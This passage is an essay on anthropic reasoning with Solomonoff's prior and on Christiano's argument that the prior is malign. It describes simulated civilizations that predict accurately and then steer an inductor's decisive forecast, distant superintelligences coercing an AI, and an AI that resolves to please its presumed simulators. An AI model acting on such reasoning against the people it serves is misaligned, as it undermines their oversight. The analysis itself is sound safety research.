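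If there are 2^40 computers, identifying one by serial number takes 40 bits. Suppose that "the computer beside the black hole" takes only 25. Both pointers fit all the past data of the inductor in that computer, but it gives the landmark 2^15, or about 33,000, times as much weight as the serial number. If someone then moves the black hole to the computer next door, the inductor predicts with near certainty that its next inputs will be its neighbor's. It will be wrong, and will drop the landmark as soon as the inputs differ. Gathering more of the same data could not have prevented the mistake, because both pointers gave identical predictions while the black hole stayed put.

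If measure is also what you should care about, it might seem worth spending resources on a unique arrow pointing at yourself so that a search will find you more easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gave this example. Nelson repeats it and thinks that recommending the arrow counts against a theory. Dai replies in the same thread that, all else being equal, the theory might imply that you should prefer the arrow, but it doesn't follow that you should spend resources on one, and it isn't clear how much measure an arrow would add.

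Christiano has defended one such consequence, that a mind running on a computer with thicker wires has more weight. Suppose a computer running a mind has wires two atoms thick, and it is sliced lengthwise into two computers with wires one atom thick. It is hard to say when one mind became two. If a pointer picks out a layer of atoms, the thick computer had two pointers all along, one for each layer, and each thin computer has one. The total never changes, so it doesn't matter when the second mind appeared. But this means a mind on the thick wires has twice the weight of a mind on the thin ones. Carlsmith observes that a simulated person should then pay a good deal to move to a computer with thicker wires, although they would notice no difference.

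He calls the general effect "soul magnetism" and finds it very hard to believe. Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, each time with no memory of any other waking. On his machine, you should be 75 percent confident each time that you are in room 1. A bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 is then worth $5 on average, so you should accept it. But you will accept it in both rooms and lose $40 overall. He doesn't expect to walk out of the room and find a 1 on the door three times out of four, and I doubt many readers would.

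But unequal weights also make infinite worlds manageable, as Carlsmith accepts. Someone could try to keep the differences small and let them matter only when the number of observers is enormous. Each additional observer would then add almost as much as the last, so a theory with a trillion times as many people would regain most of the advantage it has under SIA. It is difficult to weaken the magnetism without also weakening the protection against the presumptuous philosopher, because both come from the same fact about pointers.

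### Nobody knows the shortest pointer

All these cases depend on two assumptions. The first is that the shortest program for your observations computes a world and then reads the observations out of it. The second is that these two jobs take up separate parts of the program. Carlsmith thinks the first is more likely to be true than the second, because a program might save bits by mixing the two jobs. For instance, it could use its own code for the laws of physics as a coordinate, which would make whoever lives at that coordinate extremely easy to find.

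The ceiling on headcount more or less holds despite this objection. As long as a mixed program still computes a recognizable world, a few extra instructions would make it print that world instead of reading from it, so mixed programs can't outweigh the world by more than a fixed factor. But the objection leaves no confidence about particular cases. Carlsmith illustrates this with a coin toss that creates ten people on heads and ninety on tails. If the coin lands heads, the rooms have prime numbers from left to right and progressively larger hats from right to left, with a singing pigeon on every second hat. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10 and SSA gives 1/2, regardless of these details. Under UDASSA, the answer depends on whether the shortest pointer on some arbitrary machine uses primes, hats, pigeons or something nobody has thought of.

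He also asks why he isn't a quark. It should be easy to write a pointer in the vocabulary of physics that reads off the history of some particle, and much harder to write one that reads off what a person sees, because "person" and "sees" are not terms of physics. Finney had noticed that his principle seemed to suggest one might be a table or the number 3. He proposed comparing only objects of about our own kind and complexity, which helps but brings back something very like a reference class.

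*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, reconstructs an argument by the blogger cube_flipper about the part of the pointer that turns physics into experience. The argument divides a hypothesis into physics, a "phenomenal bridge" that gives the experience at any location, and a location. Computationalists believe that experience depends only on which computation a brain or machine carries out, so their bridge has to recognize a computation in raw physics, perhaps through layers of logic gates, machine code and programming languages. Each layer seems to add bits. A bridge that reads experience directly from, say, the electromagnetic field might be much shorter. If shorter hypotheses are more probable, the argument goes, computationalism is probably false.

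The post's author resists the conclusion, suspecting that there is a short general definition of when a physical system carries out a computation. Nobody has found one, and the author allows that any such definition might be uncomputable, in which case no program could use it. A commenter points out that the comparison could reverse for someone who kept moving between kinds of hardware, since a bridge tied to particular physics would need a new clause for each kind. The argument is at best inconclusive about consciousness, but the same doubt about layers applies to a pointer that reads an ordinary sensor.

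Carlsmith thinks the universal prior may well be a reasonable ideal, but that people who apply it to anthropic puzzles are mostly guessing, and often guess that it supports what they already believed. He advises against resting important decisions on it. I think he is right about individual verdicts. In the dispute about reasoners, his criticism applies to the figures for the length of a pointer, which are all guesses, but not to the ceiling, which is a theorem.

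### Why Dai gave it up

Dai abandoned his own proposal, and *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007) gives one of his reasons. He imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you. You and any copies must then say whether it landed on 0, and you will all necessarily give the same answer. If you are right, he will support your family. There are 91 of you if the die lands on 0 and one of you for each of the other nine outcomes, so counting copies makes the probability of a 0 91 percent. But Dai would answer "no", because that answer gets his family supported in nine outcomes out of ten.

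Finney replied that the example proves too much. If the copies lived apart for some days until they had become 91 different people, he argued, most of us would find it compelling that we are probably in the larger group, but we would still bet the other way for the sake of the family. Dai took this as support for his own view and asked why we should bother computing a probability if we then ignore it. He preferred to consider directly the outcomes he cared about and how much weight each one has.

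When Dai later reposted the argument in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a commenter pointed out that specifying which copy you are takes about log2(90), or 6.5, extra bits. If pointers identify copies this way, the copies share the weight that a single person would have had, and the probability of a 0 stays at 10 percent. The example is then a bigger problem for SIA than for UDASSA. Even if the probability is 91 percent, I don't think the example refutes either, because the family collects once per outcome, not once per copy. Someone can believe that a 0 is likely and still see that "no" is the better policy.

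The second part of Dai's argument concerns the prior. There are infinitely many universal machines, and he could not imagine what would justify choosing one as the objective measure of reality. Computable structures are also only a small part of mathematics, and he saw no reason why the rest should not exist. In *is induction unformalizable?*, he objected that a believer in UDASSA could never come to accept an uncomputable phenomenon, whatever the evidence. Switching to a more powerful kind of machine would leave the same problem for phenomena that even that machine could not compute. He worried that people might build the rule into an AI, which would then be permanently unable to accept such phenomena.

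Yudkowsky answered in a later thread, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), that Solomonoff's prior does not assume a computable universe. It is meant to do about as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, including that of a physicist who reasons about uncomputable objects by computable means. This is a good defense of the prior as a tool for prediction, but it is less help to Finney, who used the prior to say what exists.

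Dai replaced probability with degrees of concern. When Nelson asked how he could be sure that the laws of physics would not change on November 1, 2007, Dai answered that he considered himself to be living both in universes where they change and in universes where they don't, but did not care much about the arbitrary ones, which have long descriptions. He described these degrees of concern as almost equivalent to odds. Unlike odds, they allow preferences that link universes, such as wanting to eat an apple in one and an orange in the other. This thinking led to updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy with the best consequences across all the situations it might be in. Description lengths can still set the weights, so an argument about bits can still apply when the weights represent concern rather than belief.

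### Starting from the observer's state

The physicist Markus Müller keeps the universal prior but drops the question of which observer one is. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), he describes a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run it in a simulation. The patient asks whether he will really wake up there. His doctor replies that a person will die, a computer will run, and there is nothing else to know. Müller thinks the patient's question has an answer, but that current physics doesn't provide it.

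Müller's theory has two postulates. The first is that everything that can be inferred about an agent at a given moment depends on its *self state*, an abstract pattern such as the arrangement of connections in a brain. The second is that the next self state follows at random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign. Neither postulate includes an external world. In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string x, and the next one is x0 or x1. The probabilities are Solomonoff's predictions, rescaled to add up to 1, but Müller reads them as a law of nature rather than a forecast.

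Müller then has to explain why there seems to be a world. A well-known result in Solomonoff's theory is that if a computable process μ generates the bits, the predictions of M almost surely approach the true chances under μ. *Law without law* (Müller 2017) proves a result in the other direction. If M itself generates the bits, then for any computable process μ, the chances that M gives will approach those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). For a process with a 20-bit program, that probability is at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

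An agent to whom this happens can treat μ as its surroundings. A short program starts in a simple state, runs forward with some randomness, and produces the agent's string of bits as part of its output. Since shorter programs have a higher guaranteed probability, the agent should expect simple laws. Müller notes that the agent's place in the world must also be simple, because the program for μ has to specify both the laws and that place, so K(μ) still includes the pointer to the agent. The agent's experiences need not be simple, just as a record of fair coin tosses need not be.

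Copies play a different role in Müller's theory. If a brain on a planet and a computer in a laboratory both hold your self state, he would say that you are the pattern they both realize. There is no fact about which of the two you are, so counting them is the wrong way to predict what you will see next. The chances still come from M, and the Kraft inequality still applies to its programs, so a world can't give its inhabitants' predictions more weight than the world itself has by realizing the same state a trillion times.

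Müller admits that the bit model is unrealistic, because its self states only grow, so an agent can never forget anything. He is working on a version that allows forgetting. The theory is also hard to test, since only the patient could learn whether he woke up. It yields simple probabilistic laws, which ordinary physics assumes, and Müller counts this as evidence for it. This is some support, but a theory that starts from a prior favoring short programs was always likely to yield simple laws.

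He deals with the arbitrary choice of reference machine by accepting as predictions only results that hold for every choice. This works for long-run limits, which are the same for all the machines. It yields no predictions from small differences in description length on finite data, because those differences depend on the machine.

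## How could reasoners inside a hypothesis steer a prediction?

A program in the universal prior may output the right bits by reading them from a place where an agent inside the program deliberately wrote them, and that agent could later write different bits. In 2016 Christiano argued that when people use the prior for an important decision, programs containing such agents are probably its largest component, perhaps by a wide margin.

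### Earlier versions

Parts of the idea appeared earlier in *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano 2011), which criticized attempts to define a person mathematically by the shortest program that reproduces the person's behavior. One problem is that the shortest program may just describe the whole universe and so give no information about the person in particular. Another arises if an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person.

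In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed a related idea, anthropic capture, as a possible safety measure. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group guide to the book, describes it as an AI thinking it might be in a simulation and therefore trying to behave in ways the simulators would reward. Later that year, in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) considered what a civilization might do if it can't work out how to give its AI good values. It could program the AI to look for "beacons" that AIs elsewhere in a multiverse had built because they expected somebody to look. He already worried that this might tempt the distant AIs to devote far too many resources to beacons to increase their own influence.

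Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (last updated March 2016) describes the same situation as an attack. Suppose an AI's goal is to do what its programmers want, and it identifies them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate so many copies of this AI that the simulator becomes the most probable cause of the keystrokes. No signal passes between them. The harm comes entirely from the AI's own reasoning about what the superintelligence would do, and the superintelligence would prefer that the AI expect the copies without anyone having to make them. Yudkowsky credits Christiano with noticing the security problem and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general version of the idea.

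The sum over programs already includes the distant world and every computable way of reading bits out of it, so Christiano's argument does not depend on an AI that looks for beacons or one that reasons about who is simulating it.

### From a camera to a distant civilization

Suppose that in 2020 somebody builds a camera for an AI, conditions the universal prior on the camera's bits, and uses the predictions to make decisions with large economic consequences. The *intended hypothesis* explains those bits with the physics of the inductor's actual surroundings and a pointer to its sensor. The pointer has to single out one camera and follow it as it moves, which may make the intended hypothesis long enough that a shorter program could print the same bits in some other way.

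The universal prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can simulate a large world with simple laws for a very long time without losing prior weight. Life may well appear there, and some of it may start to plan. Planners who expand will end up with more of the world than those who don't, so Christiano expects that they will control most of it at late enough times.

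To print anything, the program that computes this world needs an *output channel*, which is a place in the world to read and a way to encode what is there. In the Game of Life, the channel could be one cell, sampled at a fixed interval. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from 2100 onward, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move iron on and off the Moon could control what that program prints. This channel is so complicated to specify that the program has very little weight, but inhabitants of a simpler world with a simpler channel could control the output of a program with much more weight.

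Christiano later retold, as a story, how the reasoners could come to suspect that there is anything to write into. A civilization spreads through its universe, completes its physics, and finds that all the laws fit into a Turing machine with 22 states. It has also simulated enormous numbers of other civilizations and knows that perhaps one in a million of them uses something like Turing machines to define simplicity. Its philosophers see nothing deep in Turing machines, which they regard as an accident of how some societies come to do computer science. A universe that happens to be a tiny Turing machine therefore looks to them like something that would turn up in somebody's universal prior. They can't be sure, but they think it likely enough to justify spending a small fraction of their resources on trying to influence whoever makes decisions with that prior.

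The reasoners begin by listing the simplest channels through which a program could read bits from their world. If the world started from a single live cell, that cell's location is an obvious candidate. Reading a cell directly is simpler than reading it and flipping the result. Many of the channels will be beyond their control, so they concentrate on those that are both simple and easy to influence. They can write on many channels at once, and where two conflict, they can choose between them at random in proportion to their weights. In the story, they build gigantic structures, run high-energy experiments whose outcomes spell out the message, and put up vast numbers of cameras. They never find out whether any of it worked, and critics doubt that they could identify a channel.

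They also have to decide what to write. They study worlds in which somebody uses the prior for an important decision, work out what record that person's inductor will have seen, and copy it out. They prioritize decisions they care about and inductors whose version of the prior favors their own world, a selection Christiano calls the *anthropic update*. Different channels, and different random histories of the same world, can carry different records, so one civilization can aim at many inductors.

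### Accurate until it matters

A *manipulator hypothesis* says that reasoners in some other simple world produce the observation sequence to influence the inductor. Let x be everything the camera has recorded so far. The camera will show a 0 next, but the reasoners want the inductor to expect a 1, so they write x followed by a 1. The intended program and the manipulators' program have printed the same bits up to the end of x, so no test on past data can distinguish them.

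The inductor gives the 1 a probability of 90 percent if the manipulators' programs together weigh nine times as much as the intended hypothesis, and 10 percent if they weigh a ninth as much. Even 10 percent may be enough to change a decision. For example, a government that cancels any project with a 5 percent risk of disaster would cancel this one.

The same agents can both predict and control, which puzzled one reader of Xu's post. They predict accurately at first, because the inductor drops any program that prints a wrong bit, and later use the weight they have kept to influence a decision. If their program prints a 1, the inductor drops it as soon as the camera shows a 0, so reasoners who understand this would save the wrong bit for a decision that matters to them. In Xu's example, an inductor helps people decide which computer program to write and run next. The reasoners would want the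 answer to be a program that serves their values, ideally one that re-creates them in the inductor's world.

The LessWrong index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. In one of the earliest, from July 2018, Vlad Mikulik reduced the argument to a premise and a conclusion. The premise is that some strings have an intended generator that takes more to specify than a program simulating a reasoner who decides to output the string. The conclusion is that these simulating programs supply most of those strings' prior probability. Mikulik used "intended generator" to mean the kind of program a human would naturally think of, such as a simulated universe plus the position of a camera within it, though nothing in the mathematics identifies this program as the intended one.

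The conclusion follows easily enough if the difference in length is more than a few bits. But the premise covers only *some* strings. Mikulik found it very plausible that a few are affected but doubted that most are. The conclusion also doesn't imply harm, since reasoners who copied the camera faithfully would do none. A *malign* prior is one whose predictions in important cases are controlled by reasoners with their own aims. To show that the prior is malign, the argument needs two strings that agree up to the decision and then differ, with more weight on the false continuation than on the true one. Mikulik accepted that some reasoners might prefer the true continuation and didn't know which would get more weight, but thought that either way the forecast would mostly reflect the reasoners' preferences and carry little information about the world with the camera in it.

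### Why a detour can be shorter

Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to make it seem less strange that the shortest program that outputs a camera's bits could work by simulating another universe. The language is Python with one extra rule: outside quoted text, every letter and digit must appear ten times in a row, and the machine deletes any that doesn't. To print "Hello, world!", a programmer types ten p's, ten r's and so on, followed by the greeting in quotes. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the programmer can type exec with each letter repeated ten times and put ordinary Python inside the quotes.

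For "Hello, world!" the detour saves one character, 66 instead of 67. For a program with 1,000 letters and digits outside quotes and 500 other characters, the direct version takes 10,500 characters and the detour about 1,544. The shortest version of nearly every long python^10 program therefore takes the detour and runs as ordinary Python. If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacks, those shortest programs would not have it.

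Xu then considers an inductor that predicts what a certain person will type. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and then read off the typing. The universe may well have the shortest setup, because its initial state is simpler than that of a room with a person in it, although finding the typist afterward takes more work. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and print what they report. If that universe is simple enough, it serves as exec.

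The example shows that the shortest program can pass through an interpreter that the user never chose and wouldn't trust, but it gives no reason to think that this happens with a camera feed. Xu designed python^10 so that the detour would make the program shorter, and exec always runs the quoted code, whereas a civilization has to decide to cooperate. We also know that using exec adds 44 characters. We would have to count bits to find out whether a civilization with an output channel takes fewer to specify than a pointer to a camera, but several objections to the argument don't depend on the count.

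### Must a treacherous program be longer?

A program that prints the camera's bits correctly but flips bit number 5,000,000 needs extra instructions for the number and the flip, so it gets less weight than the program that prints every bit correctly. If all malign programs were like this, accurate ones would always outweigh them.

Xu replies that a manipulator's program doesn't have to include the flip. The program contains some laws, a starting state and an output channel. The inhabitants think of the flip themselves, and the program would be just as long if they had decided against it.

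The program doesn't need to contain the inhabitants' message either. A short program that runs for long enough can produce libraries, and the inhabitants can copy out any book they like. A commenter on Xu's post overlooks this when arguing that the inhabitants of a simple program could at most bring about some kind of life that might evolve in their own universe.

Xu's reply shows that treachery adds no length to a hypothesis, but faithful copying adds none either, so the balance between them depends on what the copiers want. Reasoners seem unlikely to put so much effort into reproducing a stranger's camera feed without some purpose. Xu speculates that some might value good predictions for their own sake and could come to dominate even forecasts that nobody else cares about, though such reasoners might also want to make our universe more predictable. Christiano expects a fraction of the reasoners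 to copy faithfully indefinitely and most to have an agenda. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the psychology of beings that nobody has observed.

### Channels out of reach

The simplest channel in a Game of Life world might be a particular cell read from the first tick onward. By the time anybody evolves, that channel has output an enormous number of bits. Nearly all of them fail to match the camera's record, so its program was ruled out long before. Much of the universe may also be too far away for its inhabitants ever to affect. If all the simple channels are out of reach in one of these ways, reasoners can influence only programs with negligible weight.

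Christiano argues, and Xu repeats, that the intended hypothesis has the same problem. A camera doesn't start recording at the big bang, so the intended program also needs instructions for when to start. These instructions can be short even if the start is late, because a very large number like 10^100 can be written in few bits. The program could also start reading only when a certain short pattern appears at a certain place. If the pattern almost never arises by chance, the inhabitants can take as long as they like to produce it.

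The comparison may even favor the manipulators. They can choose to begin at a round number of ticks, or at another easily described moment, while the camera's first moment is whenever somebody happened to switch it on. Christiano does see one advantage for the camera. It comes early in its world's history, when less is going on, so a program that searches for an interesting structure to read from has less to search through.

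Other channels may run too fast. If a program reads a cell at every tick, the inhabitants can't simulate the Earth between readings. They could calculate the answer in advance, store it and broadcast it later, but perhaps no machine in their world can set a cell to an arbitrary value at every tick. Our physics may likewise rule out full control of some channels, for example because nothing travels faster than light. Xu replies that the inhabitants would then use the simplest channel they can control. A program that reads the same cell every millionth tick needs only one more short number. Still, the inhabitants lose some of the best channels, and each loss makes the manipulators' shortest program a little longer.

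### Do rivals cancel out?

If many civilizations try to influence the same decision, about as many might push one way as the other. Foreseeing this, they might all conclude that the effort is pointless and not bother.

Manipulators who push a prediction in opposite directions would not make it accurate. Suppose manipulators together have 999 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, half of them write a 1 and half a 0, and the camera is certain to show a 0. The inductor will give the 1 a probability of almost exactly 50 percent. This forecast is worthless, even though the manipulators have gained nothing. Cancelling each other out protects the inductor only if it discourages manipulators from taking part at all.

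Xu gives reasons to think it wouldn't. Weight falls off exponentially with length, so under any one version of the prior, a single simple civilization may outweigh all the others together. Civilizations with different values also care about different decisions, so they may rarely compete. Even if a hundred civilizations of equal weight wanted different things from the same decision, each could take part with a probability of 1 percent and get about a hundredth of the gains.

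This lottery works only if each world's laws determine who takes part. If a civilization's coin toss comes from random bits that its program reads, the prior includes every outcome of the toss, and all hundred civilizations still take part with equal weight, which is a hundredth of what each had before. They would do better with a shared rule that assigns each decision to one of them. They can't talk to each other, so they would have to arrive at this rule through what Xu and others call *acausal trade*, in which each party works out what the others would agree to and keeps its side of the bargain, assuming the others will too. Christiano expects such bargains to succeed but admits that few people share his confidence.

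His other reply doesn't require cooperation. Suppose a newcomer's programs would weigh ten times as much as the intended hypothesis. With no rivals, the newcomer would hold 91 percent of the weight at the decision. If rivals already weighed 1,000 times as much as the intended hypothesis, the newcomer would hold about 1 percent. Newcomers therefore stop arriving once a share is no longer worth the effort, and by then the manipulators as a group have nearly all the weight. Crowding limits how many civilizations take part but doesn't restore the intended hypothesis's weight. The reply assumes that a single newcomer could outweigh the intended hypothesis, which again depends on how many bits each takes to specify.

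### Why would anyone bother?

Copying a distant camera's record requires detailed simulations of other worlds, and the reasoners could use the same computing power for things they value at home. Xu expects the computing power needed to be roughly fixed, while the possible gains grow with the number of worlds simulated. Reasoners in very large universes could simulate small ones with little of their computing power. Both Xu and Christiano see more difficulty where a prediction depends on exact historical detail. A rough simulation of Earth might reproduce the kind of picture a camera takes and still get a bit wrong in the first frame. Christiano concedes that this could make the prior harmless on real data. Truly random noise in the camera is less of a problem for the reasoners, because neither their simulations nor the intended program can predict it, so both have to get those bits by luck.

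The civilization can also use fewer resources on average by making the attempt in only some of its possible histories. If trying in every history gives manipulators 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, they hold 99.9 percent of the combined weight. If they try in half of their histories, they have 500 times the weight and hold 99.8 percent. If they try in one history in a hundred, they have 10 times the weight and hold 91 percent, while using a hundredth of the expected resources.

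Reasoners inside a hypothesis might not care about other universes. One of Xu's readers remarked that even an altruist would rank other universes low, since the prior is such an indirect way of affecting them. Xu agreed about the ranking but pointed out that a civilization in control of most of its universe can act on even its lowest priorities. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* supposes that the manipulators, in a world called Adversaria, care about all computable or mathematical universes. Xu describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all civilizations, because one sufficiently simple world whose inhabitants have the right motives is enough.

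The harder problem is that the universal prior is uncomputable. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* asks what it could mean for reasoners inside a program to search for worlds where somebody uses this prior, when neither they nor anyone they could simulate can use it exactly. A comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggests replacing the prior with a finite version that includes every program up to a certain length and runs each for a limited number of steps. This version is computable, though it would take an enormous amount of computation, and it keeps close analogs of the usual guarantees. The argument can work with this version only if the step limit is generous, because a low limit would stop most worlds before anybody in them had learned physics.

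Christiano instead had in mind a system that reasons about the prior abstractly, much as mathematicians reason about numbers they can't compute. The system estimates what a distant civilization would do without simulating it, so the civilization has a reason to act only if that estimate depends on its actual choice. Christiano accepts that the manipulators lose weight if few civilizations see their choices as affecting the estimate, and that the argument fails if none do. He thinks the argument is most secure when the system simulates young civilizations to see whether they commit to manipulating the prior. Members of a young civilization then have an ordinary practical reason to commit, because they may be inside one of those simulations and the result will affect the forecast.

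Manipulators and potential users of the prior also face a kind of standoff. If everyone concludes that the prior is malign and refuses to use it, manipulators gain nothing and stop. The prior is then safe, so somebody may be tempted to use it, which makes manipulation worthwhile again. Xu thinks the standoff would break if some users never noticed the danger, or lived in a universe with so much computing power that they could start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as they had invented the idea. Mikulik thought hardly anyone would act on the prior in its true form, and that the most likely exception was an AI that reasoned about it abstractly and was too naive to see the problem.

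## Do hypotheses with reasoners really need fewer bits?

The odds at an important decision depend on the difference between two lengths. The intended hypothesis has two parts:

intended = P + S

P is the length of the laws of the inductor's own world, and S is the length of the pointer to its sensor. A manipulator hypothesis has four parts:

manipulator = A + C + M + T

A is the number of bits needed to specify the laws of the reasoners' world, and C is the number needed to specify the output channel. M allows for the chance that the reasoners never make the attempt. If they make the attempt in one history out of eight, M is 3 bits. T is the number of bits needed to specify the target. If the reasoners divide their effort evenly among a million records, each record gets a millionth of their weight, so T is about 20 bits.

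The second total looks as if it must be larger, because the reasoners have to copy a record that came from one sensor in a world with different laws. Suppose they searched all worlds in order of simplicity and copied out whatever they found at every place. T would then equal P + S, and their total would exceed the intended one by A + C + M. They can do better only by being selective. If they save U bits by skipping the records they don't care about, T is P + S − U, and

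intended − manipulator = U − (A + C + M).

P and S cancel, which helps because Hutter's estimates of P alone range from 16,000 to 160,000 bits. The manipulators are more likely if U exceeds A + C + M. If U is 50 bits and A + C + M is 40, for example, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in their favor.

A critic who went through Christiano's argument line by line framed the comparison in roughly this way. Christiano prefers to count the predictions that the reasoners want to influence, because he finds it awkward to treat a small number as the difference between two giant ones. If the reasoners want to influence a billion predictions, T is 30 bits. The two methods agree if the reasoners rank worlds much as the inductor does. The critic replies that a shorter list of predictions lowers T only for records that are still on the list. If the reasoners targeted a single inductor, T would be zero, but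 they would almost certainly have picked a different inductor from the one in question.

### What the reasoners save by choosing

U, the anthropic update, is the number of bits that manipulators save by producing only sequences that matter to someone who relies on a prior favoring their own world. In the discussion under Mikulik's 2018 post, a commenter supposes that one sequence in a quadrillion is worth influencing. Manipulators who choose only among those sequences give each one a quadrillion times the weight it would get if they chose among all sequences. A quadrillion is about 2^50, so U would be about 50 bits.

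Another participant doubted that a record could be so much more useful to predict than its simplicity would suggest. They argued that whatever makes the record useful should also give a short description of it, which a program could use without containing any reasoners. Someone replied that a robot's camera "is no simpler than any other place on Earth, just more important". To find the camera by its importance, a program would need a definition of importance, which might be long.

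Christiano also gives a general argument that selection reduces the number of bits a hypothesis needs. Let q be the distribution of records that reach inductors whose decisions matter. Averaged over those inductors, no distribution gives the actual records a higher log probability than q does. For example, if there are four equally likely records, q gives each a probability of 1/4, so each takes 2 bits to encode. A distribution that gave one of them 1/2 and the others 1/6 would need about 2.2 bits on average. So reasoners who copied q would, on average, gain weight relative to every other hypothesis as the data came in. This is a theorem about averages, and it leaves open whether anybody can copy q and whether a particular inductor's record is among those q describes.

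In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu guesses that two parts of the saving total 30 to 40 bits. Perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a reference machine that favors the reasoners' world, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, which saves another 10.

### Estimates of the reasoners' world

Christiano suggested that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably run worlds rich enough for life. He estimated that, among programs that do something interesting, those with manipulators have more than one in a million or one in a billion of the weight. That corresponds to 20 to 30 bits for A, C and M together. He did not derive the figure from any particular world, and he noted that it depends on the encoding.

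Xu's example is the Game of Life, which people have written in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the shortest program because reasoners can concentrate on inductors whose machines favor them. A friend who writes such programs thinks it contains only about 4 bytes of information. A starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes, and a channel that reads one cell at long intervals might take 2 bytes. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes and gives a range of 10 to 1,000. The estimate for the starting pattern is the weakest. Some patterns of ten cells grow forever, but that is far short of evolving reasoners, and Xu claims no expertise.

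Xu compares these few bytes with the megabyte or more of information an inductor would have before making an important decision. The data would have to show that someone is using the universal prior, on a particular machine, for something that matters. A program that fits the data must therefore be about a million bytes long, which is easily enough to contain reasoners.

A commenter objected that the manipulators' program has to be shorter than the intended explanation of the data, however much shorter it is than the raw data. Xu replied that the megabyte was already the length of the shortest description, and that it made little sense to see the reasoners as competing with a "true" explanation. But if the shortest description takes a megabyte, the reasoners need a megabyte too, minus whatever they save by being selective. So the objection seems right, and the megabyte cancels out of the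 comparison, as P and S do.

Leaving out the megabyte reverses the result of Xu's calculation. Sixteen bytes are 128 bits, and the two savings total 30 or 40 bits, so the intended hypothesis is ahead by about 90 bits. Comparing Christiano's 20 to 30 bits with the 50 bits in the quadrillion example puts the manipulators ahead by 20 to 30 bits. Both calculations use guesses, and small changes to the guesses reverse the result.

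Xu's figure of 30 or 40 bits also omits the bits that the reasoners save by skipping every place without an observer, which could be the largest term. Locating a sensor by raw coordinates takes a little over 300 bits. If the visible universe contained a billion important uses of the prior, choosing among them would take only 30 bits. The saving would be about 270 bits, enough to offset Xu's 128 bits twice over. But a pointer that searches for stars, planets and people would be much shorter than raw coordinates, which would reduce the saving.

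### How many people use the prior?

Charlie Steiner expected the prior to be fairly harmless, because he assumed that complicated worlds worth influencing would far outnumber simple worlds able to influence them. In an August 2022 post, listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, he estimated the number of bits needed and changed his mind.

Someone who takes in ten million bits a second for 80 years accumulates about 10^16 bits of experience. A list of the states of the Earth's electrons is no use as an explanation, because there are about 10^51 of them and the list would be far longer than the experience. The laws of the whole universe might take only a few hundred bits, but they also produce everybody else, so the hypothesis needs more bits to specify one person. In a quantum universe with many branches, it must distinguish that person from a vast number of near-duplicates with different memories.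 Steiner thinks this could easily take 10^8 bits, since a few years of listening to the random clicks of a Geiger counter would generate that many.

The reasoners have to choose only among people who use the universal prior. If only one person ever uses it, a description of the universe nearly suffices to find that person, and Steiner expects the forecast to be manipulated. If everyone uses it, the reasoners save no bits by choosing, and describing their own world takes extra bits. With 100 billion people, it takes about 37 bits to single one out. The reasoners save all 37 if there is one user, 17 if there are a million users, and none if there are 100 billion. Steiner makes an exception for anyone easy to describe, such as the first person to use the prior for a decision that changes the world, who is exposed to manipulation however many others use it later.

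The figure of 10^8 bits overstates the advantage. A person who uses the prior in one branch of a quantum universe has near-duplicates in other branches who also use it but remember different Geiger clicks. The reasoners have to choose among those duplicates too, so most of the 10^8 bits appear in both totals. Steiner's conclusion about unique and widespread use doesn't depend on the figure. He gives the conclusion a probability of about 85 percent and regards it as mostly a curiosity, because nobody has a machine that can compute the prior.

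### An inductor that has to explain who it is

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, attributes the reasoners' advantage to the pointer. In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she describes a scenario in which you wake with no memories, surrounded by seven wizards. They say that they spent thirty years on the spell that summoned you, that creatures from an abyss are about to break into their world, Bayaria, and that only you are clever enough to stop them.

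You soon understand Bayaria better than its scholars do, but it bothers you that you can't explain why you are the Holy One and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. You accept only theories that account for your observations, which depend on who you are as well as on the laws of Bayaria. So you work out a science of "metacosmology", which studies the simple universes that could exist and what their civilizations tend to do. You find that many of these civilizations would simulate a world like Bayaria from the Holy One's point of view, and would store the simulation in the simplest physical quantities they can control. Though the theory that you are in such a simulation doesn't explain Bayaria's laws, it explains very well why you are the Holy One, so you set about pleasing the simulators.

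The Holy One is a *Cartesian* inductor, meaning that its hypotheses describe only its stream of observations and don't represent it as part of the world. It doesn't start out expecting its data to come from something that makes predictions. A pointer could just as well lead to a dust cloud or the inside of a star, so the intended hypothesis needs many bits just to single out the sensor from the rest of the universe. Simulators who care only about important reasoners don't need most of those bits. Kosoy notes that a milkmaid would find the theory less convincing, because nobody has much reason to simulate a milkmaid.

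She concludes that the details of Solomonoff's prior matter little. A bias toward simple explanations, a Cartesian point of view and the intelligence to do metacosmology would be enough to create the problem, so she expects it to threaten any sufficiently powerful Cartesian AI. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction.

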